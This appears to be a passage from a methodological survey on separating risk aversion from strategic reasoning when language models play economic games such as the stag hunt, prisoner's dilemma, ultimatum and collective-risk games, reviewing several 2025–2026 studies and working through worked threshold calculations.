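Economists often pay people for accurate beliefs, which creates another difficulty. As Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, explain, a risk-averse person can use the belief payment as insurance against a bad result in the game. Suppose Hare is worth 4, and the experimenter adds 4 points for correctly predicting the partner's action. An agent with logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.65 hunts stag, since its threshold is 0.631. Its total then depends on what it predicts:

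| Prediction | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 13 | 1 |
| Hare | 9 | 5 |

The honest prediction earns more points on average, 8.8 against 7.6. But the agent values it only as much as a sure 5.3 points, and values the false prediction as much as a sure 7.3. So it hunts stag and predicts Hare. A researcher who believed the prediction would conclude that the agent hunted stag despite expecting the other player to choose Hare, so a risk-averse agent would look risk-seeking.

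The usual remedy is to pay participants for only one of the two tasks, drawn at random, so that they cannot use one payment to insure the other. Blanco and colleagues used a design that in theory removes the opportunity to hedge, and tested whether hedging matters in the laboratory. Hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. When the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong, many participants hedged, and some changed their own play because they expected others to hedge.

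With a language model, the researcher can leave the reward out. The model then has no reward to hedge with, but it also has no stated reason to be accurate. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, suspect that this matters little because a model may have no utility function and so less reason than a person to misreport. In their experiments, adding or removing hypothetical payments had no substantial effect on how consistently four models made budget choices. They did not test belief questions.

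### Noisy choices and quantal response

The procedure so far assumes that an agent always takes the better action. Language models often don't, and their mistakes can look like risk aversion. An agent that answers Holt and Laury's ten-row price list by tossing a coin would take the safer lottery in five rows on average, whereas a risk-neutral person takes it in four. A researcher who counts safe choices would give this agent an r between 0.15 and 0.41, even though it has no attitude to risk.

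Quantal response models allow for such mistakes. In these models, an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always, and it makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For two actions, the usual formula is

share of Stag = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(U_Stag − U_Hare))),

where U is expected utility and λ is the precision of the choice. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random. As λ grows, it comes closer to choosing the better action every time. The formula resembles the one that turns a language model's internal scores into the probabilities of its possible next words, with temperature playing the role of 1/λ. The two are not interchangeable, because the scores belong to words and nothing guarantees that they track expected payoffs.

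A researcher can't separate noise from risk aversion using the frequency of Stag at a single belief. In the 9/1/8 game, a risk-neutral agent with a belief of 0.95 values Stag at 8.6 and Hare at 8, so with λ = 1 it hunts stag 65% of the time. A risk-averse agent with the same belief, r = 0.29 and λ = 2.2 also hunts stag 65% of the time. To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs choices at several beliefs. Noise affects how steeply the share of Stag choices rises with the belief, while risk attitude affects the belief at which that share passes 50%. At a belief of 0.89, the first agent would hunt stag 53% of the time and the second 48%, a difference that would take hundreds of runs to detect.

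Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, used quantal response to study how deeply language models reason about other players. They had 22 language models play 13 one-shot games and fitted a two-parameter model to their choices. The parameter τ is the average number of reasoning steps. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond to random partners, and players at each higher level respond to the levels below them. The parameter γ is meant to capture how much the structure of the game affects a player's sensitivity to payoffs. A player at level k has precision λ = γk.

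GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games, although model size alone did not determine the ranking. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped weaker models but could distract stronger ones.

Jia and colleagues' method separates depth of reasoning from noise only under strong assumptions. It defines λ as γ times k, so deeper reasoners are less noisy by definition. It also fits both parameters separately for each game. In a symmetric game with two actions and one set of payoffs, the data amount to a single frequency, which can't determine two parameters.

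The 9/1/8 stag hunt shows another limitation. With γ = 1, a level-1 player expects a random partner, values Stag at 5 and Hare at 8, and chooses Stag about 5% of the time, while a level-2 player chooses it less than 0.3% of the time. No level chooses Stag more than half the time, whatever the values of τ and γ. If a language model chose Stag in 90% of runs because it correctly expected its copy to do the same, the closest fit would be random choice, and the language model would appear not to reason about its partner at all.

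The method also leaves out risk attitude, because it treats payoffs as utilities. If Hare is worth 4, a level-1 player should prefer Stag, which averages 5 against a random partner. A level-1 player with logarithmic utility would prefer Hare, and its caution would probably appear in the fitted parameters as shallow reasoning or noise. One way to avoid this is to calculate U from a risk attitude r measured in lotteries and a belief measured by asking the agent, so that only λ is estimated from play.

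### Comparing many models

Evidence on whether risk attitude predicts cooperation is mixed for people and limited for language models. One large comparison of models measured risk-taking without lotteries.

That comparison is from Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, with neutral letters for the options. The cooperation rate is an average over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. It ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 48-fold spread. That ratio is very sensitive to the lower rate, and GPT-5 Nano's confidence interval of 1.0% to 1.9% would alone allow anything from 38-fold to 72-fold. The gap of 70 percentage points is a better measure because it changes little across that interval.

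Affonso also gives each model a risk-taking index, and 20 of the 25 scored below 0.09. Even if the other five were the least cooperative models in the study, cooperation among those 20 would still range from 23% to 71.5%. Differences in the index therefore can't explain most of the spread in cooperation.

Risk attitude could still explain it. The index is the share of rounds in which a model chose the risky option in two games of chicken, so it also depends on what the model expects its opponent to do. In the version of chicken analysed earlier, any agent that puts the chance of its opponent swerving below one in six will swerve itself, so a risk-neutral agent and an extremely risk-averse one would both score zero. A severe penalty for crashing would have the same effect, and the descriptions of the two games don't give their payoffs. Twenty models with nearly the same index could therefore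 have quite different values of r.

The average cooperation rate across the ten games may not show the effect of risk aversion, because its effects in different games may cancel out. Risk aversion works against cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can favour cooperation in another of the games, where players harvest from a shared resource and all get nothing if they take too much.

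The models also faced different opponents. Nine of the newer and larger ones played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other sixteen also played against each other and themselves. In the rounds Affonso used to study reciprocity, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents. Haiku cooperated in 68.5% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and 5.1% after its opponent defected. At those rates, facing the same mix of moves as Opus would raise Haiku's cooperation by about 14 points, nearly half the gap between the two models' cooperation rates. This estimate is rough because opponents that reciprocate also respond to how the model itself plays.

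The final round is more informative about risk. The prompts stated the number of rounds, so in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, a selfish agent does better by defecting, whatever its risk attitude. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, GPT-5 Nano in 0.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in none. Gemini had cooperated in 54.1% of second-to-last rounds. These averages also include a shared-resource game, but outside that game, risk attitude alone can't account for the differences. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as an end in itself, or may not reason backwards from the last round.

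Wang and colleagues did use a separate risk task, the bomb risk game, and gave the same four models a public goods game. They collected 100 answers per task from each. The comparison with human players came out as follows:

| Model | Boxes opened | Contribution to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fewer than people | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Half; more than people | More than people |
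| Llama 3.1 8B | Fewer than people | No significant difference |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mostly half; more than people | Less than people |

DeepSeek and Qwen looked about equally tolerant of risk, but one contributed more than people did and the other less. Wang and colleagues don't report a correlation between risk attitude and contributions, and four models would be too few to establish one. In any case, risk attitude should not affect what selfish players contribute in a linear public goods game. A stag hunt would be a better test of risk-driven cooperation.

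A habit of choosing the midpoint could also produce a misleading correlation. DeepSeek opened half of the boxes and contributed half of its money every time. If several models chose the midpoint in both tasks and others did not, boxes and contributions might move together across models. The answer format can also matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with a list of options, 55% of the comparisons across their games changed significantly. If the risk task and the game use different formats, an effect of the format could hide a real link between them or create a false one.

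It is also unclear what should count as a separate observation in such a correlation. With people, each participant contributes one risk score and one decision in the game. Repeated runs of one model differ only by chance, unless earlier parts of a conversation affect later answers. Different models would work better, but there are few of them, and those from one developer share much of their training. Personas can supply any number of observations, but a model given a cautious persona may take fewer risks and cooperate less simply because it is playing the character.

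### Changing the risk attitude directly

A researcher can also try to change one agent's risk attitude, instead of comparing agents, and see whether its play changes to match. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* did this by telling Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B that they were risk-averse or risk-seeking. The models chose a target in a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. The prompt gave the payoffs, 5 points for catching the stag together and 1 for a hare, and each hunter's distance to the animals.

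If a lone stag hunter gets nothing, the threshold belief in this game is (1/5)^(1−r). It is 0.20 for a risk-neutral agent, 0.32 at r = 0.29 and 0.45 at r = 0.5, so risk attitude can change the choice over a much wider range of beliefs than in the 9/1/8 game. Both models shifted in the direction of the instruction. Without the instruction, Llama was neutral or leaned towards the stag, and Mixtral leaned towards the hare. The paper attributes a ceiling effect to the small grid.

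Each condition has 15 decisions, one for each arrangement of the grid, made at temperature zero. With so few decisions, the categories are coarse. Eight hares and seven stags count as neutral, while ten hares and five stags count as risk-averse, so changing two decisions can move a model from one category to the other. The instruction may also have affected the model's choices by changing its beliefs, for instance by leading it to infer from the distances that its partner was less likely to hunt the stag. Asking each version of the model to estimate that likelihood would have helped to check this.

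Researchers can also try to change a model's risk attitude by altering its internal activity. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) first had Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, choose between pairs of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying odds. After each choice, they kept the gamble the model had picked and replaced the other with a random one. Across 3,000 choices, the gambles it preferred came up more often, so their frequencies gave a map of its preferences. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each gamble, and used regression to find the pattern of activity, called a steering vector, that best predicted those preferences. Adding this vector to the model's activity should make the model seek risk, and subtracting it should make the model avoid risk.

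They tested the vector on new choices, such as one between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. It moved the choices in the intended direction, as did a second vector based on certainty equivalents. A third vector, built from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", had little effect. This suggests that the first two vectors captured something about how the model chooses between gambles, beyond the vocabulary of risk.

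Zhu and colleagues did not test any games, and another of their results would complicate such a test. The same vectors changed how risky the model rated 150 real-life activities, including trusting a stranger with personal information. A vector that makes strangers seem safer could also make a model think its partner is more likely to hunt stag. Any increase in cooperation would then come partly from a changed belief. It may be possible to separate the two effects, because the vectors most strongly affected choices in late layers of the network and risk ratings in earlier ones. A researcher could steer only the late layers and check that the model's stated belief about its partner stays the same.

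Even a clean intervention of this kind would show only that a strong enough risk attitude can change a model's play. Suppose an instruction raises a model's r from 0.07 to 1, and the model switches from Stag to Hare while its belief stays at 0.92. The switch doesn't explain why an uninstructed copy chose Stag, because at that belief it would have chosen Stag with any r between 0 and about 0.5. The instruction also creates a risk attitude that the model may never have on its own.

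To test whether risk attitude affects uninstructed play, a researcher has to remove a model's existing attitude. If a model with an r of 0.29 chooses Hare, the researcher could steer it until it is risk-neutral in lotteries, confirm that its belief has not changed, and let it play again. A switch to Stag would mean that its ordinary risk aversion had kept it from cooperating. If it still chose Hare, something else would be the cause. The lottery procedure that Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim used with people is close to this test, and it did not change how often participants chose Stag.

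## Changing the partner and the length of the game

The most direct test for strategic cooperation is to keep the agent's payoffs fixed and change either what its partner is likely to do or how the partner can respond. If the agent's choices change as a best response would, its cooperation depends on what it expects the partner to do.

Suppose a researcher tells an agent how reliable its partner is in the 9/1/8 stag hunt:

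| Chance that the partner hunts stag | Average payoff of Stag | Standard deviation | Risk-neutral agent | Agent with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 1.7 | Stag | Stag |
| 0.90 | 8.2 | 2.4 | Stag | Hare |
| 0.80 | 7.4 | 3.2 | Hare | Hare |

Both agents respond to the partner, so both cooperate strategically. But a less reliable partner also makes Stag riskier, because its payoff is lower on average and varies more. When the partner's reliability drops from 0.95 to 0.90, only the risk-averse agent switches away from Stag. The switch shows that this agent responds to the partner, but it would not have switched without its risk aversion. To measure the effect of risk aversion, the researcher still needs a lottery with the same odds.

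The direction of the change matters too. In the stag hunt, a strategic agent and one that copies its partner will both cooperate more with a more reliable partner, which is why GPT-4o-mini's response to random partners was hard to interpret. Chicken distinguishes them, because the best response to a partner who usually swerves is to go straight, while a copier would swerve.

### Reactions to the partner's last move

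Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, changed the partner's previous move directly. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the 5/3/1/0 payoffs and the neutral labels L and R. Instead of letting a game run, they told each model what had happened in the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four of them did as follows after the other outcomes:

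| Model | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% |

The fifth, GPT-5, cooperated 54% of the time after it alone had defected.

If a model had cooperated in the previous round, its next move depended heavily on what its partner had done. The models differed more after they had defected. Llama cooperated more if its partner had cooperated, Gemini cooperated more if its partner had defected, and Claude and GPT-4o did the same thing either way.

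Gemini's answers resemble win-stay, lose-shift, a rule under which a player repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. The player needs only its own score to follow this rule, without any expectation about the partner. Reacting to the partner's last move is therefore weaker evidence of strategic reasoning than it seems.

One way to tell the difference is to fit competing models of learning to a long series of choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) does this for the inspection game, in which a worker decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect. A worker who learns only from payoffs repeats choices that earned high payoffs, while one who reasons about the employer also predicts how working today will affect the employer's later choices. A learning model that included this prediction explained human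 play well. Language models looked more like payoff learners, or like players who did not learn at all, until a prompt led them to reason about the other player. Even the payoff-learning model reproduced their play poorly, because their choices followed rigid patterns.

Pal and colleagues also varied the probability that the game would end after each round. A higher probability leaves a partner less opportunity to reward or punish. For a risk-neutral player choosing between conditional cooperation and constant defection, the threshold belief rises from 0.005 when that probability is 1% to 0.06 at 10%, 0.14 at 20% and 1 at 50%.

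Claude and Llama did not change their strategies. Llama played grim trigger throughout, but this does not show that it was following a default. A player who thinks its partner has a 30% chance of being a conditional cooperator should cooperate at each of the first three values, and Pal and colleagues calculate that Llama's strategy remained an equilibrium at all four. Claude's strategy was easier to exploit. A constant defector playing against it alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, which averages the same 3 points as mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, constant defection does better than mutual cooperation if the game may end at any time.

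Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the game became more likely to end. A strategic player would do this, but so would a risk-averse player, and sooner, because its threshold for cooperating is higher.

### Known and unknown last rounds

A partner cannot respond to anything that happens in the last round, so telling players when the game will end removes one reason to cooperate. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested this with two agents who chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. For each agent, the best outcome was attacking a peaceful partner, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The game ended as soon as either agent attacked, or after ten periods if neither did. One version told the agents about the ten-period limit, and the other told them that the number of periods was unknown.

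GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games of each version. An attack ended 65% of the games when the length was unknown and all of them when it was known. Sonnet went from no attacks to an attack in every game.

Knowing the game's length made a difference mostly after the first period. Agents attacked in the first period of 51 of the 80 unknown-length games and 60 of the 80 known-length games. Among games that began peacefully, only 1 of 29 ended in an attack when the length was unknown, compared with 20 of 20 when it was known. All but one of those 20 attacks came before the final period.

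Some models' reasoning worked backwards from the final period, where attacking dominates, to the conclusion that they should attack at once. That conclusion depends on the sizes of the payoffs, but the prompt only ranked the outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0, and nothing follows an attack. In period nine, attacking a peaceful partner earns 5, while waiting earns 3 and then 1 from mutual attack in period ten, so attacking is better. If the outcomes are worth 5, 4, 2 and 0 instead, waiting earns 6. Period nine is then a stag hunt in which waiting is better only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to wait as well. A risk-averse agent would need more confidence than that, so caution could account for some of the early attacks.

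Pal and colleagues got a very different result. Their five models played one another, and copies of themselves, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted either "at least" or "exactly" ten rounds. When the length was open, every model cooperated throughout. When it was fixed, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no other round, and the other four models never defected.

GPT-5 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that an attack ends Chupilkin's game, leaving the victim with the worst outcome and no chance to retaliate. An agent that expects an attack next period therefore has a strong reason to strike first. In the ordinary repeated game, a player who loses one round can defect in the next.

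Chupilkin also let agents send each other public messages, which reduced the share of games that ended in an attack from 65% to 42.5%. The payoffs were the same and the messages were not binding. Almost all the attacks came in the first period, 51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them. By Chupilkin's description, agents could read messages only in later periods. Most of the reduction therefore happened before agents had read any messages, so it can't be explained by reassurance from what the messages said. The agents may have expected messages to help later, or the mention of communication may have made the prompt sound more cooperative.

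### Similarity and expected correlation

A researcher can also change how an agent expects its partner's decision to relate to its own. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told nine models that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X ranging from 0 to 100. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

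Suppose an agent reads a score s as the probability that its partner will make the same choice, and assumes that the partner otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s on average and defecting is worth 1, so a risk-neutral agent should cooperate when s is above 0.5.

Without a score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. With a score, six of the nine models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o's choices were close to random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

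Expected correlation is a belief about the partner that affects the odds an agent assigns to each outcome, whereas risk attitude affects how the agent values those odds. Consider two risk-neutral agents who both think their partner has a 50% chance of cooperating. The first thinks the partner's choice is independent of its own, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 2. The second is sure the partner will choose as it does, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. If a researcher asks how likely the partner is to cooperate, both agents answer 50%, but the first defects and the second cooperates. To detect the difference, the researcher has to ask how likely the partner is to cooperate if the agent cooperates, and how likely if it defects.

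Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason like the second one. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends defection even against an exact copy. GPT-5.4 mini's explanations followed the causal argument.

Risk attitude can still affect the choice at intermediate scores. Under the same assumptions, the threshold is 2^(−(1−r)), which is 0.61 at r = 0.29 and 0.71 at r = 0.5. An agent that first cooperates at 70% could be moderately risk-averse, or it could be risk-neutral and doubt that the score is accurate. Gemini 3 Flash switched sharply at 50% when allowed the most reasoning, but more gradually when allowed less. The gradual switch therefore looks more like imprecise calculation than a stable dislike of risk.

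Risk attitude is irrelevant at a score of 100%, because the agent can be certain that its partner will make the same choice. Similarly, in Chicken at 0%, the partner is certain to do the opposite, so going straight is safe. Gemma 4 31B, which mostly swerved when it had no score, never swerved at 0%. Gemini's swerving rate fell to 70%.

In the stag hunt, the models often chose Stag without a similarity score, and low scores made them choose it less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Stag less often at scores below 80% than with no score, but still at least half the time. A low score makes it less likely that the partner will also choose Stag, so Stag's payoff is lower on average and less certain. The experiment had no question about the models' beliefs and no lottery with the same odds, so it can't show how much of the drop came from risk aversion.

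Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested the effects of correlation and identity separately. Across seven models and over 200,000 decisions, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This suggests that when a model cooperates more with its copy, it does so because it expects the copy to decide alike, not because it prefers its own kind.

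There is some evidence that similarity scores affect cooperation through more than beliefs about the partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, three models cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. When the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a player decides, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma largely ignored it, while Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. The word "similar" may itself have encouraged them to cooperate.

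### The dictator and ultimatum games

In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject an offer, leaving both players with nothing, whereas in the dictator game the partner must accept it. A player who offers more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game seems to be taking the possibility of rejection into account.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave both games to ten models with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Five of the ten generally offered more in the ultimatum game. The share of the money that five of the models offered at two of the stakes shows how much the comparison can vary:

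| Model | Dictator, 20 rupees | Ultimatum, 20 rupees | Dictator, 2,000 rupees | Ultimatum, 2,000 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 50% | 13% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 45% | 25% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 17% | 50% | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 39% | 20% | 40% |

The first row may describe GPT-5, since that is the version the appendix lists.

Polachek and colleagues classify the first three models as strategic and the last two as failing to distinguish the games. Sonnet 4.5 fits neither label well, because it offered less in the ultimatum game at 20 rupees and twice as much at 2,000. A small difference between the games can also be misleading, because a model that already gives away half as a dictator has little reason to offer more when the partner can refuse, even if it understands the threat. GPT-4's lower offers are harder to defend,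 because the partner's power to reject gives a proposer no reason to offer less.

For the models that do offer more, the extra amount mixes foresight with risk aversion. Suppose a proposer has 100 rupees to divide, would give nothing as a dictator, and can make one of three offers:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Average amount kept | Equivalent sure sum at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 48 | 28.8 |
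| 40 | 90% | 54 | 48.6 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

A risk-neutral proposer offers 40, and one with r = 0.5 offers 50. Both expect a 10% chance that an offer of 40 will be rejected, but the second gives up another 10 rupees to avoid that risk. A risk-neutral proposer who thought an offer of 40 had only an 80% chance of acceptance would also offer 50, since offering 40 would then leave them with an average of only 48. So the offer alone does not show whether the proposer is more pessimistic or more cautious.

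If the prompt gave the chance of acceptance for every possible offer, and the model believed it, a difference between 40 and 50 could no longer come from beliefs about the partner. The researcher could then replace the responder's decision with a chance device that accepts at the same rates, as in the Risky Dictator game, to test whether the model also dislikes being rejected by someone.

The prompts in the actual experiment encouraged the belief that low offers would be accepted, by pointing out that a responder who wants as much money as possible should accept any positive offer. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, weighed this against its knowledge of human experiments. In one run with 20 rupees, it considered offering 1, noted that people often reject offers below 20%, and settled on 5 as "a safer bet". That explanation includes both an expectation about the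 responder and a wish to avoid risk, but doesn't show how much each contributed to the offer.

### Stated reasons as evidence

Chupilkin tried to sort such explanations into motives, using recurring phrases to classify the reasons that agents gave in each period of the attack game. When the length was unknown, 50.8% of entries expressed hope for continued cooperation and 27.9% gave precautionary reasons, such as avoiding the worst outcome. These figures do not measure the shares of strategic and risk-driven behaviour.

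Long games count for much more than short ones in these percentages. A peaceful game produces 20 entries, one per agent in each of ten periods, while a game that ends in the first period produces two. If the agents gave a reason every time, the 28 peaceful games produced 560 of about 666 entries, and the games that ended in an attack produced the other 106. About 186 entries (27.9%) were precautionary, so at least 80 of them came from games in which nobody attacked. An agent could therefore express caution without attacking.

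The precautionary category also combines different motives. An agent may attack because it expects its partner to attack, or because attacking has the best worst-case outcome, regardless of what the partner is likely to do. GPT-5 described attacking as the "maximin, risk-dominant choice", which names a decision rule and a property of the game but doesn't indicate how likely it thought an attack was.

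The reasons may not have come before the choices. The prompt asked for an action, a message and the reasoning, in that order, so if the models filled in the fields as listed, they wrote their action before explaining it. Models such as GPT-5 may reason privately first, but the recorded explanation could still be a justification written afterwards. Chupilkin cautions that the logs are generated text and do not reveal hidden mental states with certainty.

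*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classified reasons in more detail. Groups of seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds and could join an institution whose members reward or punish one another. GPT-4o then sorted the models' explanations into economic reasoning, social cooperation, risk management, and control and strategy.

The risk management category is too broad to identify an agent's risk attitude, though separating it from economic and social reasons is useful. It includes risk aversion, a dislike of complexity, and avoiding retaliation. An agent that contributes because it expects punishment is cooperating strategically, since it is responding to what others will do. The clearest difference that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe within this category is in how often agents cited complexity. Agents in groups whose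 cooperation collapsed did so 26.9 percentage points more often than agents in groups whose cooperation grew.

The largest difference overall was in cooperative arguments, which agents in the increasingly cooperative groups used 63.4 points more often than those in the collapsing groups. This doesn't show that the arguments caused the contributions, because a model that habitually contributes will probably explain its choices in cooperative terms, just as one that habitually keeps its money will probably mention self-interest.

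Stated reasons are more useful as hypotheses to test in further experiments. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a language model checked the other models' reasoning for 17 possible justifications, with risk aversion as a separate category. Personal gain was prominent at every similarity score, and concern for total welfare was mostly absent. As the score rose, more explanations, up to 96%, argued that similar players would reach the same decision. Some models also worked out the 50% threshold.

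If that calculation guides the choice, raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10 should lower the threshold to 20% or 10%. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma approached full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. The stated reason predicted choices the models had not yet made, which is much better evidence that it guides them than the explanation alone.

A researcher could test the precautionary attacks in a similar way, by telling an agent that its partner cannot attack in the first period. An agent that attacks only out of fear should then wait, so one that still attacks must have another reason, such as the higher payoff from striking a peaceful partner.

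## Choices that no risk attitude can explain

An action is dominated if another action gives a higher payoff in every possible case. Cooperating in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an example. Neither risk attitude nor a belief about the partner can justify choosing a dominated action. In a dominance test, the researcher finds a situation where cooperating is dominated and checks whether the agent cooperates anyway. If it does, it isn't choosing by its own payoffs as the prompt states them.

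Risk attitude can be ruled out as an explanation only if a single other action pays more whatever the partner does. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which an action is strictly dominated if some random mixture of other actions pays more on average against every choice the partner could make. Suppose one action always pays 4, a second pays 10 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, and a third pays 0 if the partner cooperates and 10 otherwise. Tossing a coin to choose between the last two pays 5 on average whatever the partner does, so the sure 4 counts as strictly dominated. A risk-averse agent with square-root utility would still prefer the sure 4, because its utility is √4 = 2, while the coin toss has an expected utility of √10/2, or about 1.58.

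The alternative must also have a higher payoff in every case, which makes the action strictly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if the alternative's payoff is never lower and sometimes higher. If an agent is sure that the two payoffs will be equal, it loses nothing by choosing the weakly dominated action, so a belief can justify that choice. In one tournament in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, six strategies were weakly dominated and none were strictly dominated, so beliefs could have justified any of the six.

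No risk attitude can explain cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. But an agent may still cooperate because it values its partner's payoff or expects a similar partner to decide as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* quotes two explanations from Kimi K2.6, both at a similarity score of 50%. In one run, the model cooperated and explained that shared reasoning made mutual cooperation attainable. In another, it defected and explained that defection was dominant and had the higher minimum payoff. A cleaner test needs a situation in which cooperating helps nobody and the partner's choice makes no difference.

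### The collective-risk game

Huynh and colleagues tested five models in a game that contains such situations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and everyone then sees all six contributions. If the pool reaches 120, players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a single lottery wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. Contributions are never refunded. The fair share, an equal split of the target, is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

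If everyone pays the fair share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). The two amounts are equal at p = 1/2, so a risk-neutral group does best by contributing nothing when p is lower and exactly meeting the target when p is higher.

This benchmark describes what is best for the group and doesn't predict what each player will do. One player can't reach the target alone, so nobody paying is a Nash equilibrium even at p = 0.9. Everyone paying the fair share is an equilibrium only when p is at least 1/2. At p = 0.1, a risk-neutral player whose payment decides whether the group succeeds should pay no more than 4 units.

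Each model played in groups of six copies at eleven values of p from 0 to 1, with ten games at each value. The average total contribution per player at four of these values was:

| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
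| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Best for a risk-neutral group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 |

Four models each contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk. Their averages below p = 1/2 differed by at most 0.2 units from their averages at or above it. Grok contributed far more. It gave more at high risk in this run, but the increase largely disappeared when Huynh and colleagues repeated the same prompt. In the original experiment with these rules, people responded to the risk: half of the groups reached the target at p = 0.9, and none did at p = 0.1.

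How often groups reached the target is a poor measure of how well the models played. Gemini and Grok reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players kept 20 units on average and Grok's kept 5. Qwen reached it in only 2 of 110 games because nearly all of its players contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last.

Qwen's missing payment isn't a dominated choice. In 106 of the 110 games, the pool was too far short for any one player to make up the difference in the last round, so a player who expected the others to skip did best to skip too. That expectation is harder to defend when Qwen played with five scripted partners who always paid 2. Qwen still skipped the last payment, and the group missed the target by 2 units in 47 of 50 games. If the partners paid again, paying the last 2 units was the better choice even at p = 0.1, because Qwen would have kept 20 units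 for certain instead of 19.8 on average.

### How much risk aversion would explain flat contributions

A flat line at positive risk could still come from risk aversion. Suppose the other five players contribute 100 units between them, so that the sixth player's fair share decides the outcome. Paying it leaves 20 for certain. Paying nothing leaves 40 with probability 1 − p and otherwise 0. With the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r) and r below 1, the player prefers to pay if

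20^(1−r) ≥ (1 − p) × 40^(1−r).

Dividing both sides by 40^(1−r) gives (1/2)^(1−r) ≥ 1 − p. Taking logarithms to base 2 then gives

r ≥ 1 + log₂(1 − p).

| Risk p | Average kept by paying nothing | Smallest r that justifies paying 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |

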